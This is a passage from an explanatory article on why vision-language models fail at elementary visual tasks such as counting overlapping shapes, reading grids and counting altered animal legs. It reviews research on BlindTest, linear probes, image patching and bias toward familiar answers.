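# AI models that reason well but see poorly: uneven competence, how it misleads, and how to test for it

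## What uneven competence is and how AI models take in images

An AI model has uneven competence, which many writers call jaggedness, when it succeeds at tasks that people find hard and fails at tasks that people find easy. By late 2026 the contrast had become extreme. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary questions from Google DeepMind, opens with recent AI work in mathematics: computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The same page has a picture of coffee mugs and the question of how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

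Most of the well-studied cases involve vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Their errors are usually in elementary perceptual skills, the visual judgements most people make without training, such as counting a few objects, telling left from right or following a line. These skills matter because they are often prerequisite skills, meaning that a larger task can't be done reliably without them. A model that interprets a chart has to see which curve is which, and a model that operates a computer has to find a button before it can click it.

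People who set exams rarely check such skills, since they can safely assume that a candidate who interprets a chart can also see it. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that tests designed for humans are full of such unstated assumptions, which may be false of a model. In people, Mitchell writes, one skill often predicts similar skills, but in AI models it often does not.

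### Absent or unreliable, misread or misused

A wrong answer to the mug question doesn't show whether the model lacks the skill or has it but is unreliable. If it lacks the skill, it will fail every time it is asked, whereas an unreliable model will be right on most attempts and wrong on some. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, makes a similar distinction between decisive failure on a task and performance that looks adequate but is unstable.

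A single score doesn't show whether a model lacks a skill or has it but uses it unreliably. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a set of tasks in one attempt each, a figure that researchers call pass@1. If it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, extra attempts change nothing. Over four attempts, it solves 90 percent of the tasks at least once (pass@4) and 90 percent all four times (pass^4). If it instead has a 0.9 chance of solving each task, independently at each attempt, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99 percent, while pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. So a low pass@4 suggests a missing skill, and a wide gap between pass@4 and pass^4 suggests an unreliable one. Real models have both problems. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can correct much of the unreliability, but it doesn't help when the skill is missing.

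Errors also differ in where they arise. In an error of perception, the model misreads the scene, for instance by mistaking a pale patch of background for steam. In an error of reasoning, the model reads the scene correctly but uses that information wrongly. Asked how many mugs are not steaming, it correctly works out which ones are, then reports the number that are steaming. Both errors can produce the same wrong number, so the final answer alone seldom shows which one occurred. In an intermediate case, the correct reading is present somewhere in the model's internal numbers but doesn't appear in what it writes.

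### From picture to answer

Providers limit how large an image their models receive, so a picture may be shrunk first. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide for the Claude models, lists limits for recent models of 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 patches (the small squares described below). For older models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches. Anthropic's software scales down anything larger. The company's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels, which shrinks to 924 × 1,307 under the older limits and loses about a quarter of its pixels. OpenAI gives a similar example for its model GPT-6 Astra, where a 2,048 × 2,048 image shrinks to 1,600 × 1,600 at the "high" detail setting but stays at full size at the default setting. Small print and thin strokes can therefore disappear before any neural network has processed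 the image.

The software then cuts the image into patches, which the model treats like words in a sentence. This design goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can classify images very well from a sequence of patches. Using patches reduces computation. A standard transformer compares every item in its input with every other item, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. A 224 × 224 image, the example in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so patches require about 38,000 comparisons instead of 2.5 billion. Claude models use patches of 28 × 28 pixels, and OpenAI's recent models use 32 × 32.

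Next, the vision encoder converts each patch into a list of numbers, or vector, that the language part of the model can use. It flattens the patch's pixels into one row, multiplies them by a matrix learned in training, and passes the result through many layers, where each patch's vector takes in information from the others. This is how a patch that shows a curved bit of china can acquire numbers that mark it as part of a mug. How precisely the vector records where an edge runs inside the patch depends on how far training rewarded that precision.

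Many designs place a small network called a connector between the vision encoder and the language model. It converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model works with, and in some models it also reduces their number. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as one formula:

VLM(x, σ) = LM(FLAT(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ)))

Here x is the image, ψ is the vision encoder, CONN is the connector, σ is the question, φ turns the question's words into vectors, FLAT joins the image and question vectors into one sequence, and LM is the language model. To find out what the connector does to an image, the researchers took a collection of bird photographs and found each photograph's nearest neighbours, the ones with the most similar vectors, before and after the connector. They also measured how often a similarity search returned the right species in its first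 five results.

| Model | Vectors before connector | Vectors after connector | Neighbours that stayed the same | Right species in first five, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 | 576 | 40% | 21.8%, 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 576 | 64 | 39% | 30.8%, 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 | 144 | 8% | 11.7%, 26.4% |

The connector changes which neighbours are nearest in all three models, and search accuracy falls in LLaVA and Idefics2. The neighbours change most in Qwen2.5-VL, yet its search accuracy more than doubles, so such a change doesn't necessarily mean that information is lost. Li and colleagues found more direct evidence of loss in a second experiment, where they trained networks to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output and mapped the patches that were rebuilt least accurately. Those patches tended to be relevant to the question. For example, when asked for the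 fifth number in a photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered 18, and several of the patches that held the right answer were among the worst preserved.

Finally, the language model receives the vectors for the image and the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. In some models, such as Llama 3.2, the language model's layers access the encoder's output directly, without the kind of connector described above.

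Losses at this last stage are hard to spot from outside the model, so researchers look for them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers to test whether those numbers contain a given piece of information. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes recovered the positions of objects from the vision encoders of three models with 100 percent accuracy, but were less accurate on the language models' layers. However, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information about which parts of an image belong to which object builds up through the first two-thirds of the language model's layers, then drops steeply.

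In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the whole chain with a task that requires almost no interpretation. They showed models a square grid of coloured cells with a key (say, white is 0, red is 1, blue is 2) and asked for the same grid in numbers. GPT-5-mini copied 97 percent of the 6 × 6 grids without a mistake, but none of the 9 × 9 grids. Gemini-3-Flash copied 97 percent of the 9 × 9 grids and 70 percent of the 12 × 12 grids without a mistake. At 20 × 20 it produced no perfect copy, though it got 88 percent of the cells right. The researchers also trained a small probe on the vision encoders of open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. At 12 × 12, the written answers of Qwen3-VL-8B were right for 35 percent of cells, about what guessing among three colours would give. The probe on the same model's encoder recovered every cell of much denser grids, up to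 32 × 32.

Zhang and colleagues call this gap "digital agnosia", after the neurological condition in which a patient's eyes work but recognition fails. Comparing the probe with the model somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on such grids and gives the whole layout at once. The model had no practice and had to write 144 numbers in order without losing its place. The open models' errors cluster towards the right and bottom of the grid, which suggests that they did lose their place. Still, the encoder evidently kept far more information than the model wrote down.

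The encoder also loses detail. The images were 512 pixels wide with 16-pixel patches, so in a 64 × 64 grid four cells share each patch. On that grid, the probe's accuracy fell to 55 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69 percent for InternVL3.5-8B. The probe was more accurate on cells well inside a patch than on cells split by a patch boundary. Whether a small detail survives therefore depends partly on where the boundaries fall, which a person looking at the picture would be unlikely to consider. The scores are already dated, and OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5-mini for shutdown, but its successors still take in images as patches.

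Anthropic and OpenAI warn developers about the resulting limitations. Anthropic describes Claude's object counts and coordinates as approximate. OpenAI lists difficulty with counting, rotated images, lines that differ only in being solid or dashed, and precise positions, such as those of chess pieces. Neither company's guide gives error rates for these problems.

### Moravec's paradox and the word "jagged"

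The mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines long predates vision-language models. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers with comparative ease, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox, and Moravec explained it by evolution. Sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the brain does them so well that they feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because the brain is still bad at it, so it may be much easier for a machine to match.

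A skill's age cannot be the whole explanation. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, points out that basic communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. On Erdil's account, a skill that is hard for computers must be old and must have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction all that time. Erdil also argues that this surprises people because they judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers outdo the average one. Mathematics looks hard because mathematicians differ enormously in ability, while telling which mugs are steaming looks trivial because nearly everyone can do it at a glance.

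In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He objects that nobody has ever tested it and that the pattern may only reflect which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Nobody discusses tasks that are easy for both people and machines, like judging how bright an image is, and few discuss tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. When those tasks are left out, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines will look inversely related. Computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. This is a strong objection to using the paradox as a forecasting rule. But uneven competence requires only that the order of difficulty can differ between people and machines, which Narayanan's argument doesn't rule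 out.

The term "jagged" came later, in a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues on an experiment with consultants. The paper described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as difficult. *Organization Science* published it in March 2026 (Harvard D^3, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). Press accounts such as The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) credit the related term "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who used it in a post on 25 July 2024. According to O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

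Karpathy's sense is the stronger of the two because it pairs impressive successes with failures on very simple problems. *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. Karpathy qualifies both the successes and the failures with "by human standards", since a machine that acquired its skills differently need not find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do.

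*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small example, not involving images, in which the problems that are hard for a model differ from those that are hard for a person. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Every starting board was scrambled at random. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new boards, but when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and lost. It assigned its initial mistakes a probability of more than 97 percent, so its output showed no sign of uncertainty. It failed because its training data contained almost no easy puzzles, since only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. For this model, the number of moves left, which makes a board easy or hard for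 a person, mattered much less than how often similar boards appeared in training. Commercial models train on far more varied material, and their gaps will rarely have such a clear cause.

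## Crossing lines and overlapping circles: where visual detail is lost

The two circles in Karpathy's example also appear in BlindTest, a set of seven simple visual tasks that Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues introduced in *Vision language models are blind* (2024). They first posted the paper on 9 July 2024, sixteen days before Karpathy's post, and added experiments in later versions, the last from March 2025. They modelled the tasks on an optometrist's eye exam but didn't use actual eye charts, because those are on the internet and may be in a model's training data, and because GPT-4o already read them very well. Unlike an eye chart, which shows separate symbols, BlindTest places shapes close together, across one another or inside one another. Its questions require almost no knowledge or reasoning.

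The researchers tested four commercial models that were among the best available at the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two wordings of each question, next to the score expected from guessing. The circle and pentagon tests are two versions of the same task.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
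| Count the crossings of two bent lines (0, 1 or 2) | 33 | 42 | 67 | 43 | 75 |
| Tell whether two filled circles overlap or touch | 50 | 76 | 94 | 86 | 91 |
| Name the letter inside a red oval | 6 | 74 | 83 | 72 | 88 |
| Count 5 to 9 overlapping circles | 20 | 41 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| Count 5 to 9 overlapping pentagons | 20 | 20 | 24 | 2 | 78 |
| Count 2 to 5 nested squares | 25 | 56 | 87 | 65 | 92 |
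| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5 | 40 | 39 | 36 | 74 |
| Count the single-colour paths between two subway stations | 33 | 53 | 53 | 31 | 58 |
| Average | 24 | 50.23 | 58.48 | 45.73 | 77.84 |

The four models averaged 58.07 percent, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 77.84 percent. It correctly answered 90.8 percent of the questions in ChartQA, a test of chart reading, but miscounted the crossings of two lines in a quarter of the drawings.

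The researchers assumed people would score 100 percent, which is probably a little generous. In *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026), fifteen people averaged 95.83 percent on a different set of elementary perceptual tasks. They scored 85 percent on the hardest task, recognising letters in flat drawings.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet erred in opposite directions when judging whether two circles touched. When the gap between the circles was a twentieth of their diameter, GPT-4o answered correctly only 18 percent of the time, much worse than guessing, because it usually reported contact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 82 percent of the time at that gap but only 64 percent when the circles overlapped by the same amount. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues note that it often answered "No" when in doubt, so some of its success on narrow gaps came from a habit of denying contact.

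Gemini 1.5 Pro counted five overlapping circles correctly every time but never counted six correctly. When it miscounted more than five circles, it answered "5" in 99.74 percent of cases, probably because five interlocking circles make the Olympic logo. Relying on a familiar pattern over the image accounts for part of the low scores on this task.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also varied the image size, line thickness and wording. Most models did about equally well at all three image sizes, which suggests the original pictures had enough pixels. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step didn't help either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, averaged 71.59 percent, against 72.75 percent for ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

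### More space between the shapes

To test whether the models had misunderstood the questions or couldn't count to nine, the researchers kept the questions and moved the shapes apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66 to 100 percent on circles and from 78 to 100 percent on pentagons. With three extra spaces between the letters of a word, it named the circled letter 95 percent of the time. In its 40 errors, it named a neighbouring letter 12 times, took the oval for part of the letter 13 times (reading a circled "a" as "@", for example), and read "q" as "g" 15 times.

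Only some models came close to perfect scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro still struggled to count more than six shapes, however far apart they were. Subway lines with fewer bends raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 30 points but GPT-4o's by only 2. The gains rule out misunderstanding the question as the main cause of errors, at least for the Claude models. They are consistent with crowding causing the errors, but don't show which part of the model fails. Wider spacing would help whether the vision encoder blurred neighbouring shapes together or the language model mixed up shapes that the encoder had kept apart.

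### Later scores on BlindTest

The weakness that BlindTest exposed in 2024 has largely disappeared from some newer models. The model card for Qwen3.5-27B, by Alibaba's Qwen team, lists BlindTest scores of 75.8 percent for GPT-5-mini, 85.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 96.7 and 97.0 percent for three Qwen3.5 models. The research firm SemiAnalysis dates the first Qwen3.5 release to February 2026, about nineteen months after BlindTest appeared.

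A score of 97 percent on BlindTest doesn't show that a model has acquired the general skill. A computer program draws the test's pictures, so a developer could produce any number of similar ones for training. Qwen3.5-27B got 96.9 percent on BlindTest but no higher than 44.6 percent on BabyVision, another collection of elementary visual tasks. The 2024 work remains useful for its attempt to find where in the model the detail is lost.

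### What a linear probe can show

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues looked for the missing detail with linear probes. They took two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion parameters and Phi-3.5-vision with 4.2 billion, and drew 11,100 new pictures of two circles. The vision encoder turned each picture into a set of patch vectors v₁ to vₙ, which the researchers averaged into a single vector h. The probe then computed

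p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the circles overlap. The encoder stays as it is, and training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. Geometrically, the probe places one flat boundary in the space of possible vectors, with "overlapping" on one side and "separate" on the other. The researchers trained it on 8,880 pictures, used 1,110 to choose the best version and tested that on the last 1,110. They did the same for crossing lines, with three possible answers instead of two and 6,300 pictures. They also repeated both experiments on the vectors that leave the connector.

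| Model and task | Probe on encoder | Probe after connector | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision, crossing lines | 99.47% | 99.58% | 33.14% |
| Phi-3.5-vision, two circles | 99.82% | 99.73% | 73.21% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, crossing lines | 100% | 100% | 37.78% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, two circles | 100% | 100% | 83.63% |

On crossing lines, both models scored roughly at chance, but a linear classifier trained on a few thousand pictures got almost every answer right using features from the models' own vision encoders. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language model receives the information it needs but fails to turn it into the right words.

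A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network and that a very simple calculation can extract it, but not that the language model ever learned that calculation. As with the colour grids in *Grid2Matrix*, the probe was trained on the task, and the model may not have been. In one of the BlindTest researchers' checks, a probe trained on circles just short of touching or just overlapping also worked perfectly on circles further apart or more deeply overlapping. A probe trained only on those easier cases did badly on the close ones. So even with ideal access to the encoder's output, a classifier needs difficult examples to learn where the boundary lies, and a language model's training may have included very few.

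Probes can also succeed by memorising their training pictures. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, guarded against this by shuffling the labels at random. A probe that does well with the true labels but not with shuffled ones is picking up something in the vectors rather than fitting noise. They placed probes after the vision encoder, after the connector and on the language model's output in a range of open models. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

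| Task | Encoder | After connector | Language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Counting 1 to 4 objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds and counting, the drop occurs in the language model, and the connector loses little or nothing. Chandhok and colleagues trace the trouble with breeds to LLaVA's training, where only 0.17 percent of the examples used to connect images with language concerned fine distinctions between dogs. A larger language model helps somewhat. In the related LLaVA-NeXT, going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of written answers about breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 percent, still far below the 91 percent a probe reached using the encoder's output.

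In the bottom row, by contrast, a probe on the encoder identified left, right, above or below correctly only half the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. But the encoder's output must have held more about position than the probe found, because the written answers were right 63 percent of the time, and 74 percent in the 13-billion-parameter version. A language model can't recover facts about a picture that its input doesn't contain, and the questions didn't give the answers away, since a text-only model scored 25.6 percent without the picture. Chandhok and colleagues' own results therefore cast doubt on their conclusion that the encoder loses this information.

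A likely reason is that the probe averages all the patch vectors and so discards which patch each one came from, whereas the language model receives them in order. Probes in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* recovered object positions, which also suggests that encoders keep position quite well. A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one, since the information may be there in a form that the probe can't use.

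Encoders can also register a change that barely affects a model's answers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (September 2026) selected 83 images on which Qwen3-VL scored as almost insensitive to visual changes, then trained probes on the encoders of six models to tell altered versions from the originals. Both versions of a picture went into the same part of the data, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a picture from training. A more flexible classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, beat a linear probe by at most 0.02, so the signal the encoders carried about the change was easy to extract.

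### The same grid in text and in squares

Outsiders can't put probes inside commercial models, but they can change how a picture presents the same information. Levental's *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (February 2026) did this with fifteen grids of 15 × 15 cells, each cell either filled or empty. One version of each grid used typed characters, "#" for filled and "." for empty, and the other used black squares on white. Both were image files, so the models had to use their vision systems for each. Levental asked Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking to transcribe the grids without using code or image-processing tools.

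Levental scores the results with F1, a measure that combines two questions: how many of the cells a model marked as filled really were filled (precision), and how many of the filled cells it found (recall). Suppose a grid has 10 filled cells and a model marks 8 cells, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 75 percent, and its recall is 6/10, or 60 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

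F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 67 percent

Plain accuracy would overstate the models' performance, because most cells are empty. The grids had about 60 filled cells out of 225 on average, so a model that left every grid blank would get about 73 percent of the cells right but have an F1 of zero.

| Model | F1, text symbols | F1, filled squares | Accuracy, filled squares |
|---|---|---|---|
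| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 73.3% |

With squares, no model was meaningfully more accurate than a blank grid would have been. Claude marked about 45 cells per grid and earned an F1 of 29.6 percent. The same number of marks placed at random would have earned about 25 percent, so Claude located the squares only slightly better than chance.

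The three models failed in different ways. Claude marked too few cells. ChatGPT marked too many, up to 133 on the densest grids, where at most 94 were filled. Gemini did best on the five sparsest grids of squares, averaging 68 percent, but on denser ones it repeated the same L-shaped pattern whatever the picture showed. It also failed on the densest text grids, which explains its lower score there.

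Levental suggests that the models behave as if they had two routes for visual information, an accurate one for text and a vaguer one for everything else. This describes their behaviour, not their internal structure. A simpler difference between the pictures could also be responsible. In the text version, even empty cells contain a mark, so a reader can count along a row. In the squares version, empty cells are blank and neighbouring filled cells merge into one black area. Levental tested part of this on Claude by adding gridlines, which raised F1 only from 29.6 to 32.6 percent. Gridlines separate the cells but don't put a symbol in each one, so the text version still has the advantage of something to read in every cell.

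BlindTest contains a similar comparison from two years earlier, in which the four models counted the rows and columns of grids. When the grids were empty, they answered correctly only 34.37 percent of the time on average. Adding one English word to each cell, with the gridlines unchanged, raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.13 to 53.03 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 59.84 to 88.68 percent.

Levental's experiment is small, with one set of instructions and one run per condition, except that Gemini had a second, worse run that the table leaves out. Levental also used the companies' public websites, which may compress or resize uploaded images. These limitations don't easily explain a gap of 34 to 54 points in the same direction for three companies' models, especially given the BlindTest result. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, also cites an experiment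 in which text-only models did better on made-up spatial problems than vision-language models that received the same information as a picture.

### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these failures: the encoder records too little detail, the language model doesn't use detail that the encoder did record, or the model registers the features of a scene without attaching them to the right objects.

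The first explanation is that the encoder loses the detail. In most vision-language models, it processes the picture before the question plays any part, so it can't examine the gap between two circles more closely when the question is about that gap. It has to keep whatever any future question might need. It also learned mainly from ordinary photographs, and the exact size and position of a circle on a white background are hard even for people to put into words. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues proposed this explanation before they had any probe results. Levental points to earlier findings in the same direction, including that CLIP, a widely used encoder, confuses some pairs of pictures that look clearly different to people. *Grid2Matrix* shows, with its densest colour grids, that the encoder does lose details when they are small enough.

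But the BlindTest shapes are not that small. In the largest images, the smallest gap between the largest circles is about 14 pixels wide, and the probes read even the close cases almost perfectly. Qwen3.5-27B also has a vision encoder in front of its language model, and it scores 97 percent. So a coarse encoder is probably not the main problem for simple shapes at ordinary sizes.

The evidence favours the second explanation for these tasks. Besides the probes, it includes a comparison of two versions of LLaVA-OneVision that have the same encoder but different language models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that the larger version was much better at naming circled letters and counting shapes. The results for text grids also fit this explanation, because the training data of language models contains a great many sequences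 of characters and very little about unnamed black squares.

Kanade and Ganu trained a model on many examples of their perceptual tasks, and accuracy rose by only about 11 percent. This is some evidence against the second explanation, because training should have closed the gap if lack of practice were the only cause. The evidence is limited, though, because they set the difficulty of their tasks by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often, so their pictures may well be harder for the encoder than two circles are.

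The third explanation is the binding problem, psychology's term for the question of how a mind combines separately registered features into objects. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle, so a system that only records which features are present can't tell them apart. Kanade and Ganu cite 2025 research by Campbell and colleagues that links failures like those on BlindTest to this problem. In the 2025 experiments, models did worse, much as people do, when a search required a combination of features, such as finding the one red circle among red squares and blue circles.

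Several BlindTest errors look like binding failures. All four models could spell the word with the oval drawn over it and could identify a red circle by itself, but they often said the oval was around a neighbouring letter. Reading a circled "a" as "@" is the reverse mistake, because it merges the letter and the oval into one object.

Other results fit the binding explanation less well. In two of Kanade and Ganu's tasks, models looked at flat drawings of shapes. In one, they had to count a given shape in a cluttered picture. In the other, they had to link shapes with colours, which should be harder if binding is the bottleneck. GPT-4o scored 23 percent on the counting task and 75 percent on the linking task, while OpenAI's o3 scored 40 and 81 percent. Clutter evidently lowered scores more than the need to combine features did, although the two sets of pictures also differed in other ways.

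Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues ran probes on only two of their seven tasks, which they chose because the images and questions were the simplest. Both tasks involve just two objects and a question about the pair, so they don't require binding, which means matching each feature to its object. The circled-letter task does, because the circle has to be matched to one letter among as many as twenty. Near-perfect probe scores on two circles therefore don't show whether an encoder's output contains that match in an equally simple form.

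## Counting legs and stripes: when prior knowledge overrides the image

Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to answer "5" when it saw overlapping circles like those in the Olympic logo, probably because of prior knowledge, which is what a model expects from its training before it sees a particular picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by asking models to count features in altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas shoe with four stripes.

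They made 1,392 pictures of seven kinds, using image generators for the animals and logos and computer code for the rest. The questions avoid naming the subject, as in "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five recognised every subject and answered every question correctly. The table shows their average results on the main test, as percentages of all answers.

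| Subject | Alteration | Correct | Usual answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2 | 94 | 4 |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of stripes, points or circles | 6 | 93 | 1 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9 | 89 | 2 |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26 | 68 | 6 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2 | 93 | 4 |
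| Optical illusions | Half redrawn to reverse the right answer | 51 | 49 | 0 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22 | 43 | 34 |
| Average | | 17 | 76 | 7 |

About 91 percent of the wrong answers were the usual answer. The illusions inflate the average accuracy because half of them are in their original form, where the well-known answer is right. Without the illusions, accuracy falls to 11 percent. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so the models can't have known them from training. For the grids, the "usual answer" is the number that fits the pattern in the surrounding cells.

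Repeating the questions helped little. Over five runs, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most frequent answer 93 percent of the time. They averaged 18 percent correct per run and answered only 27 percent of the questions correctly in at least one run. Their stated confidence averaged 91 percent.

### Recall or poor perception?

These errors could still come from poor perception, if the models failed to see the extra leg and gave the usual number instead. Several further experiments by Vo and colleagues bear on this.

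Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and cut the share of usual answers from 76 to 35 percent. This suggests that recognising a familiar subject prompts the usual answer. Cropping also makes the legs fill more of the picture, but size alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since tripling the pictures' resolution added less than three points. However, other wrong answers rose from 7 to about 27 percent, so models that no longer gave the usual answer often miscounted.

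Adding the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas", had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy by 4.5 points even though the logo itself was unchanged.

Instructions to be careful barely helped. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. On the animals, telling them to locate each leg before counting added 0.7. GPT-4.1 improved much more with a stronger hint. Its accuracy rose from 10 to 61 percent when it was shown labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal and warned that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. With the same hint, o4-mini gave the usual number of legs in only 13 percent of its answers, down from 97 percent, but it still rarely counted correctly, and its accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8 percent.

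The researchers also trained a linear probe on the vision encoder of a small LLaVA-OneVision model. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95 percent accuracy. The model scored 50 percent, no better than guessing, and answered "4" for 99 percent of the five-legged mammals. As with BlindTest's crossing lines, the encoder had recorded information that the model's answers didn't reflect. But the model scored only 66 percent at distinguishing four plain rectangles from five, so it counted poorly even when prior knowledge didn't favor either number.

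The legs in these images can be counted. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at objects, scored 74 percent on the altered animals, compared with 2 percent for the five much larger commercial models. Moondream-2B returns a list of coordinates, and the researchers took the length of the list as its count.

These results show that the models strongly favour the usual answer, but not that they count correctly and then discard the result. In many cases they may never reach a reliable count, and give the expected number instead. Counting can also fail when there is no usual number to recall. Sina's *AI数不清楚自己画过的三角形* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes in a picture with 96.5 percent accuracy and recognised individual parallelograms with 95.9 percent accuracy, but counted the parallelograms in the whole picture correctly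 only 72 percent of the time.

### Results from newer models

GPT-5, the newest model Vo and colleagues tested, averaged 31 percent. It scored 85 percent on chess pieces but only 5 percent on animal legs.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same subject with its usual number of some part and with a different number, such as a car with four wheels and one with six. Choosing from four options with test-time reasoning switched off, the models averaged 91.6 percent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. In 77 percent of the errors on altered pictures, the model chose the usual number. The score on altered pictures is higher than in the earlier test, but this doesn't show that models have improved, because many of the changes are easier to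 notice, such as a giraffe with five heads.

Models gave the usual number for roughly two-thirds of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of those with parts added. Accuracy was 69 percent when the right answer was two and fell to 20 percent when it was seven or more, which again suggests that weak counting contributes to the errors.

Three attempts to reduce the errors had small effects. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some pictures were altered. Switching on reasoning in four open models added 3.8 points.

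The two teams found different effects of model size. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones, perhaps because they had memorised more. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models usually did better on altered pictures, with Gemma 3 as the exception.

### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

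A model that recalls how many legs an animal has, instead of counting them, will do very well on ordinary pictures of animals because the remembered answer is correct. Most other perceptual weaknesses lower a model's score on any test that requires the missing skill. For example, a model that can't follow crossing lines will do badly on ordinary pictures of them.

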